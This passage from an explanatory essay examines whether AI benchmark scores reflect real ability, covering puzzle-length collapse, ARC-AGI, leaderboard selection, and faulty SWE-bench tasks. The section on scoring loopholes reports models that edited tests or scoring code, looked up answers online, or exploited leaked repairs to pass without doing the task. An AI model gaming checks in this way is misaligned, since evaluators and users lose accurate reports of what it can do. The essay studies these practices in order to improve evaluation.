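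A third study, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the team that tested questions needing two facts), planted shortcuts in the chain of thought itself. It compared ordinary chains of thought with a *recursive model*, which opens a new, empty context for each part of a problem, solves that part there and passes back only the answer. To compute add(square(double(2)), 1) with only the last digit kept, the recursive model finds that double(2) is 4, that the square of 4 ends in 6, and that adding 1 gives 7. In an ordinary chain of thought, all the earlier working stays visible. In one experiment, an intermediate value always equalled the final answer in training, so a network could learn to copy that value instead of computing the answer.

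With enough data, the ordinary chain of thought matched the recursive model on in-distribution tests. But its accuracy collapsed on problems only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer that sees the whole chain can imitate the recursive model with only slightly more layers, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the collapse.

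They explain the difference with a standard result about a learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits its data. If the intended rule takes $k$ bits to describe and there are $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

$$\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Giving the learner a million times as many rules to choose from adds about 20 bits to the description of a rule. With 10,000 examples, that raises the limit on its error rate by only 0.14 percentage points, so letting a model see everything barely changes the limit in-distribution. But the shortest rule that fits may be to copy a number from earlier in the chain, and the limit doesn't apply to that rule's errors on other distributions.

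The recursive model's training examples helped it considerably because they already divided each problem into self-contained parts. In Enström and colleagues' logic experiment, a conventional program provided similar help by keeping track of proved facts. If nobody knows how to divide a problem, hiding the earlier steps could remove information the model needs.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known test of reasoning models on longer problems came from researchers at Apple, some of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used four puzzles whose size they could vary without changing the rules:

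- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one;
- Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers have to change places;
- River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there;
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

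A program checked every move, and a solution counted only if all its moves were legal and it reached the goal. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested o3-mini.

The models without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and all of them failed completely on the largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell steeply at seven or eight disks and was at or near zero by ten. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew. Close to the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write shorter ones, although they were well below their length limit.

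Shojaee and colleagues also put the standard algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The researchers took this as a further sign of weak reasoning, but it also suggests that the models failed for some reason other than not knowing the method.

### A thousand moves without a slip

Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten disks need 1,023. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the puzzle with probability

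$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36.$$

The table gives the chance of a complete solution for other sizes and levels of accuracy.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate per move is enough to make accuracy collapse suddenly. A model that has learned the rule and gets 99% of its moves right would solve most five-disk puzzles but almost no eight-disk ones. A collapse on longer puzzles, like the falling accuracy in *Faith and Fate*, therefore needn't mean that the model is using a shortcut.

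A constant chance of error at each move doesn't explain all the results. It wouldn't make a model write less as a puzzle gets harder. It would also lead to the first mistake at about the same point whatever the number of disks, but the models sometimes failed earlier on very large puzzles than on medium ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so the model may have had little practice. This would fit a reliance on familiar solutions, but they had no access to the training data and couldn't confirm it.

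### Replies and reruns

In June 2025, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* made two main objections to the Apple study. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Anthropic's Claude Opus and later described it as a joke that had been taken too seriously, but one of its points is plainly correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the Apple study included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures.

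The other objection was that the models ran out of tokens for their answers. Some answers included a note that the list of moves would stop there to keep the answer short. The token limit can't explain the whole collapse. At about ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write 64,000. The limit becomes a problem only at about 13 disks. The reply's token estimate was much higher because it assumed that the length of the answer grows with the square of the number of moves, which would be true only if the model kept rewriting the whole list.

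According to the reply, models could also write a correct program for solving Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. This is good evidence that they know the method, but many textbooks contain such programs, so the models may have memorised one.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Reasoning models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable. On Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. The earlier River Crossing scores were therefore largely due to impossible puzzles, but the difficulty with Tower of Hanoi was not an artefact of the test.

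In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models the plan and all the necessary information for long tasks, so that the models only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. Many models became less accurate as they went on, partly because earlier mistakes in their context made further ones more likely. Reasoning models mostly avoided this, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go. Errors in a long solution are therefore not always independent, and they can build up even when a model isn't relying on a shortcut.

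In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues later used a small language model to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked the model for one move at a time, gave it the current position and the strategy, and took repeated votes on each move. The result shows that occasional mistakes on individual moves can be all that prevents a model from completing a very long solution. It isn't evidence of reasoning, because the model didn't have to find the method or keep track of the puzzle.

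Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple study with the gold medals that reasoning models won soon afterwards at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two results are compatible because an olympiad proof requires a difficult idea but seldom a thousand consecutive steps, whereas Tower of Hanoi requires applying a simple rule many times. Neither result shows how a model handles a problem whose rules it has to discover.

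### Puzzles that resist practice

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the test-taker applies the rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and the tasks used for scoring are kept secret, so memorising answers shouldn't help.

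For years, language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on it, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public tasks, which the rules allowed. The ARC Prize Foundation then released the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15,154 entries in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By March 2026, both versions were effectively saturated, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers \$2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The article gave much of the credit to scaffolding, software that lets a model propose, test and revise its answers.

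There are signs that practice on similar puzzles improved ARC scores. According to ARC Prize, one prize-winning entry was a network with about 7 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a typical language model. It was trained on ARC-style puzzles and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, but only about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A respectable score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore didn't require broad abilities.

Language models receive the grids as numbers, each of which stands for a colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, says that models used the right colours without being told which colour each number stood for. They must have seen material about the benchmark in training, so the format was no longer new to them, though this doesn't mean that they knew the hidden answers.

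### New games mistaken for old ones

The third version replaces the grid puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes environments handmade by human designers, with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. The player sees a coloured grid and has to try the available actions to work out what they do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline, so a model can clear some levels and still score close to zero.

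In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why the scores were so low. The foundation wrote down a winning strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare it with the models' reasoning, and had a person check the findings.

Both models kept mistaking new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about key combinations was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It had inferred the rules of the whole game from a resemblance on the screen, and it wasted its actions testing them. Such resemblances are often a useful guide, but the designers of these games had deliberately avoided copying known ones.

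Other failures resembled the bad fraction-cancelling. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The player actually had to match shapes and push them, but the first level was easy enough to clear without knowing this. The theory failed on the second level, and the model never recovered, because clearing the first had seemed to confirm it.

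*Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, an article by The Decoder, presents the Breakout mistake as an example of models interpolating between learned patterns instead of forming abstract rules. The evidence is suggestive, but GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate mode that encouraged it to explain itself, not from its scored runs.

The test conditions may also have contributed. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that the *harness*, the software connecting the model to the game, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Without a record of why it made each move, a model may return to old guesses. OpenAI found this with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and has an obvious interest in the explanation, but the size of the improvement makes it credible.

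### From under 1% to 62.7%

Scores on the standard harness rose quickly over the following months. The table shows results on the *semi-private* games, which the foundation doesn't publish but has to send to companies' servers when it tests their models.

| Date of result in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
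| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. It scored at least 96.7% with this harness at every level of reasoning effort, including none, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. So most of the remaining failures on the standard harness involved trouble keeping track of earlier work rather than an inability to figure out the games.

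Outside researchers had already shown how much the surrounding software matters. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. They reported a score of 99% for a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing either model's weights. They used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. The result is for the public games, and the foundation hasn't verified it.

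Scores on public games can be a poor guide to scores on hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private one. An entrant in the foundation's 2026 competition also found that checks on the public games didn't reliably predict the hidden score (ARC Prize, 2026).

Astra's rise is therefore strong evidence against the claim that models of this kind can't learn the rules of a game they haven't seen. The games were unpublished, so it couldn't have recited solutions. It also kept notes on objects, positions and planned moves in a compact notation of its own, as one would expect from a model that had worked out the mechanics. On the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

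It is unclear whether the games were out-of-distribution for Astra. The public games show the format, and a developer could make thousands of similar ones for training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company did this. A model trained that way might still have to learn each new game's rules, but those rules would resemble ones from its training. Such training could also explain some of Astra's advantage over people. The human baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed a level, and those players were members of the public who tried about nine games in a session.

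If Astra has become better at learning unfamiliar rules in general, its ability should carry over to settings that look nothing like the ARC-AGI-3 games. If it has mainly learned how those games work, its score should fall when their conventions change. ARC Prize acknowledges that all of its games have fixed, predictable mechanics and definite goals, so ARC-AGI-3 scores alone can't establish which explanation is right.

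## 2024 to 2026: models trained and chosen for their benchmark scores

OpenAI had an obvious reason to train GPT-6 Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, whether or not it did, because high scores help to sell models. A developer can raise a score without leaking test questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result, or by training on tasks that resemble the benchmark. A model can also exploit a loophole in the scoring, usually without its developer intending it.

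### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard based on votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores $s$ with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from wins and losses:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 22 points means that users prefer the model about 53% of the time.

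*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that some companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10 private models on the site in early 2025.

Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, and that each measured score includes random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The highest of the 27 is then expected to be

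$$\mu + \sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 27\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{26}\,\mathrm{d}x \;\approx\; \mu + 2.0\,\sigma,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the normal curve. For two versions the gain is 0.56 standard deviations, and for 50 it is 2.25. More versions help less and less, but even the second one helps.

For evenly matched models, $\sigma$ is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. So the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points from luck after 1,000 votes each, or 13 after 3,000.

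Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. But a company that can publish whichever score is higher benefits even when the gap is only noise.

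The two sides disagree far more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives conflicting figures for its own simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives $2.25 \times 6.3$, or about 14 points, so for luck alone LMArena's figure is much closer. (Both sides have an interest. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena also denies favouring large companies, and says that any provider could test as many models as it had room for.)

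LMArena also argued that picking the best version is good, because the versions really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 11 points, the top scorer of 27 versions is expected to score $2.0 \times \sqrt{15^2+11^2}$, or about 37 points, above the average version. About 65% of that lead, or $15^2/(15^2+11^2)$, is real, and fresh votes would gradually remove the other 13 points or so.

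The real part of the lead still reflects only the preferences of people who vote on this site. If voters prefer a version because it is chattier, it will keep its lead in fresh votes, however well it does at anything else. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

On a benchmark with fixed questions, luck adds less to the best version's score, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong. If the correlation between their scores is $\rho$, the expected gain from choosing the best is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation for a family of fine-tuned Qwen models. It was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they treated MMLU subjects as the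 sample. For 27 versions, the gain would be about 1.5 standard deviations in the first case and 0.6 in the second. An outsider can't know the right figure for a company's private models.

On many leaderboards, correcting for selection hardly matters because the differences between models are already too small to mean much. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant, even without a correction for selection.

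### Training tasks modelled on the test

Companies on Chatbot Arena also receive the prompts that users send to their models. To test how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. LMArena reasonably objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could differ. The experiment still shows that training can raise a score on one kind of prompt with little benefit elsewhere.

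Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks something like this may be common. In a November 2025 interview, published by Dwarkesh Patel as *Ilya Sutskever*, he tried to explain why models do so well on hard evaluations yet make elementary mistakes. His example was a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

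Sutskever suggested that the cause is how companies choose tasks for reinforcement learning. In the first stage of training, nobody had to choose, because a model learned from all the text available. Reinforcement learning needs *environments*, which are tasks with a way to grade the result, and someone has to decide which ones to build. He said that researchers want good scores on release day and so "take inspiration from the evals", probably without meaning to. If models also generalise poorly from the tasks they train on, their scores will overstate how useful they are.

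This is a conjecture. Sutskever offered no data and relied partly on what he had heard about other companies. He also gave another possible explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. The conjecture is still plausible, because a team that wants a better programming model has to train it on something, and benchmarks are the most convenient description of success.

He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect the second to have the better career. The analogy gives a good reason to discount a score that took a great deal of practice. But it isn't evidence that practice does harm, because the second student is more talented, and the first might have been a worse programmer without those 10,000 hours.

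Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an experiment relevant to the conjecture in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They used reinforcement learning to train some copies of small Qwen models on a benchmark's official training questions and other copies on its test questions, then compared the two on the test. The table shows the results for the model with 7 billion weights.

| Benchmark | No extra training | A tenth of the training questions | All the training questions | The test questions themselves |
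|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

A developer who trained a model on the official training questions therefore gained almost as much as one who cheated. On HeadQA, a tenth of those questions produced most of the gain, so the model probably learned the test's format more than it learned medicine, as with practice for MMLU.

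Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping the test questions unseen no longer makes a benchmark a good measure of generalisation. The near-identical scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model that had learned the intended solution from the training questions would also gain nothing from seeing the test. Reinforcement learning also gives a model little to memorise, since it only rewards the model's own attempts. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate given solutions, it scored 42.0% on MATH after training on the training questions and 64.2% after training on the test questions. The Qwen models might also have seen some of the test questions before the experiment. The researchers point out that the extra training improved the scores, but that doesn't rule out earlier exposure.

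Their stress tests give better evidence about generalisation. In one, they trained each of two models on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on five sets of problems that were less and less like them. The 7-billion-weight model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar, while the smaller model gained 2.25 and lost 3.75. Each set had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. The shrinking gain is believable because it appears in both models, but a larger test is needed to confirm that training made them worse on the least similar problems.

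In another, they changed a rule of mathematics in each problem, such as the order of operations. The model that had scored 74.8% on ordinary problems scored 41.2% on these. Faulty questions are unlikely to explain a fall that large, since three doctoral students checked a sample of 50 and judged about 95% solvable. But as in the 2026 comparison of rewards for answers and for steps, there are no scores on the changed problems from before the training, so we can't tell whether training for the benchmark created the model's tendency to use the familiar rule.

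### Loopholes in the scoring

An automatic scorer checks a proxy for success, such as whether a program passes certain tests. A model that can run code or search the web may find a way to satisfy the scorer without doing the task. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, described such a solution as cheating if it goes against what the evaluator intended, even if the model broke no explicit rule and had no way to identify the solution as cheating. Such a solution closely fits the definition of a shortcut, because it earns full marks on the benchmark but is useless to someone who needs the work done.

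The agency lists several cases that other evaluators found. Some models changed the tests or the scoring code. Others looked up the answers on the web, and the models' performance fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, agents found information about later versions of the code in the project's records.

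Loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and a fifth of the tasks have a loophole. If only one model uses the loopholes whenever it would otherwise fail, its score rises by $0.20 \times 0.40$, or 8 percentage points, and the other model looks worse.

It is often hard to tell from a score whether a model has cheated. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic therefore made versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution could pass, so any model that passed must have cheated. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. This is a reason not to assume that shortcuts disappear as models improve. A model that is better at solving problems is also better at finding loopholes, and if a loophole earned rewards during training, the model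 will have learned to look for more.

### Software repairs

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability, and most of these faults turned up in it. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair. Its solution counts only if it passes tests that the model can't see, including those the project's programmers wrote for their own repair. OpenAI built the Verified version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500.

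By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type labels in a program. The hidden tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the report, so a working solution failed if it used a different name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report.

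The audit covered the tasks that models often failed, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If passing them required inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that. The audit also wouldn't have found many tests that were too lenient, since those would mostly be in the tasks that models passed.

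Models could have learned the repairs in training, because the projects and their repairs are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its score. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task didn't clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought shows that it had memorised the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test three models for memorised content, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with up to 15 turns of questions per task. All three reproduced repairs or exact details of the wording for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many, so the audit can't show how much of any score came from memorisation.

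Because faulty tests penalise models that work only from the bug report and leaked fixes help models that remember them, a model near the top of the scale could gain more from having seen the fixes than from programming better. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

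OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July because of faulty tasks. An automated check with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI doesn't claim that the rise was false. The Center for AI Safety had reproduced OpenAI's figures for one model, GPT-5.4, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

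These figures allow a rough check on the rise. A score of 80.3% means the best model passed 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the engineers named the main fault as tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with unstated requirements or misleading instructions. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or remembered the repair, or the engineers may have judged some of these tasks too harshly.

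Still, most of the improvement doesn't depend on broken tasks. Even if the model passed all 249 broken tasks, it also passed 338 sound ones. Eight months earlier, the best model had passed about 170 tasks in total, so the number of sound tasks solved had at least roughly doubled. Leaked repairs could explain some of that increase, although OpenAI's February checks had found fewer and milder signs of leakage in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete repair.

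### Problems without a known answer

Scores on quite different benchmarks tend to rise together. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was far ahead of earlier models both on the ARC-AGI-3 games and on research mathematics. This is evidence that developers aren't only training for particular tests, since that should raise scores on those tests and leave the others ordinary. The evidence is only moderate, because a company that trained for every well-known benchmark would raise all those scores at once. Results are more convincing when they come from a test whose answers nobody could have trained on.

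Unsolved problems in mathematics meet that condition. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 open ones that he considered difficult and important. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents these as a benchmark. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It has no internet access and gets one attempt per problem, with limits of \$300 and 72 hours.

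Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one statement by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost \$218, and proved another for \$247. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more. These attempts cost over \$220,000 in total, and the 172 attempts at most of the remaining problems all failed.

A low score on this benchmark is more informative than many high scores on other benchmarks. Nobody had published a proof of any of these statements, so the model can't have recited one. Choosing the best of many attempts can't produce a false success, because a lucky guess isn't a valid proof. It can exaggerate how reliably a model succeeds, so Epoch AI keeps the extra attempts out of the score. The model works in a sealed environment, and a separate program checks the proof. The most likely weak point is the translation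 of the problems into Lean. Fifty of the Lean statements came from an existing collection, and an AI system produced the other 18. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom has since checked every statement that Epoch AI had formalised with the AI system.

Astra solved one of the two problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, so its successes weren't flukes. Without those repeated attempts, two successes against none would normally be a very small difference, because if two equally good models solved two problems between them, one of them would solve both about half the time.

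The failures don't mean much by themselves, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier settled a well-known Erdős conjecture with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. By October 29, solutions to 17 of the 68 problems had appeared, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs.

What Astra learned carried over to questions whose answers nobody knew, even if it had practised on thousands of similar problems and its proofs combine known techniques. Memorised answers or a loophole in a benchmark could not have produced that result. This is strong evidence that learning carries over in mathematics, where a program can grade every attempt, but much weaker evidence for work like the bug fixes in Sutskever's example, where passing the tests is only part of doing the job well.

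### Private, fresh and generated tests

An open problem is useful as a test only until someone solves it, and 17 problems, a quarter of Bloom's set, were solved in about two months. Epoch AI plans to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the remaining problems. So far this rule excludes nothing, because all the solutions came after June 2026 and no model Epoch AI has tested has a published cutoff later than that. If a later model's training data covered all 17 solutions, 51 problems would remain, each worth about 2 percentage points, and those are likely to be the harder ones. The method also relies on companies to report correctly when their training data ends.

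Another remedy is to keep tests private. OpenAI recommends having experts write new tasks and keep them secret, as in its own GDPval, where trained reviewers also grade the answers. It calls this expensive but increasingly necessary. Reviewing tasks is expensive too, and SWE-bench Verified still had at least 82 faulty tasks after more than 5,000 individual reviews. Outside engineers can find and report faults in public tasks, but if a private benchmark had as many broken tasks as SWE-bench Pro, its users might never find out. Secrecy also doesn't prevent selection, since a company can submit 27 versions to a private test as easily as to a public one.

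Testing models on new questions helps with both leaked questions and lucky scores. The simplest way to fix the best-of-27 problem is to choose a version using one set of questions and report its score on another, because the luck that helped it win won't carry over. LMArena announced a similar policy. If a company tests more than 10 models at once, the site will mark the published score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. If luck added 22 points to the winner's score over its first 1,000 votes, averaging in 2,000 new votes would cut that gain to about 7 points, and discarding the old votes would remove it. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules that would require companies to publish every score and limit them to testing perhaps three versions at a time.

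Fresh tests require a constant supply of new material, and new questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones. The new ImageNet photographs were harder for every model, and GSM1k needed several rounds of human checking to match GSM8K's difficulty.

Programs can generate new questions easily and without limit, but someone still has to check them. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce the changed rules of mathematics, and about one in twenty of the sampled questions wasn't solvable as written. That matters little when scores fall by 30 points, but it would obscure a 2-point difference between leading models. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the model writing the questions limits their variety.

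Generated questions are also the easiest to train for. A developer with the same generator, or a good imitation, can turn the test into a training environment with as many examples as it wants. Keeping the generator secret helps for a while. Changing what the generator varies each round protects the test for longer, because a model trained on the last round still has something new to work out.
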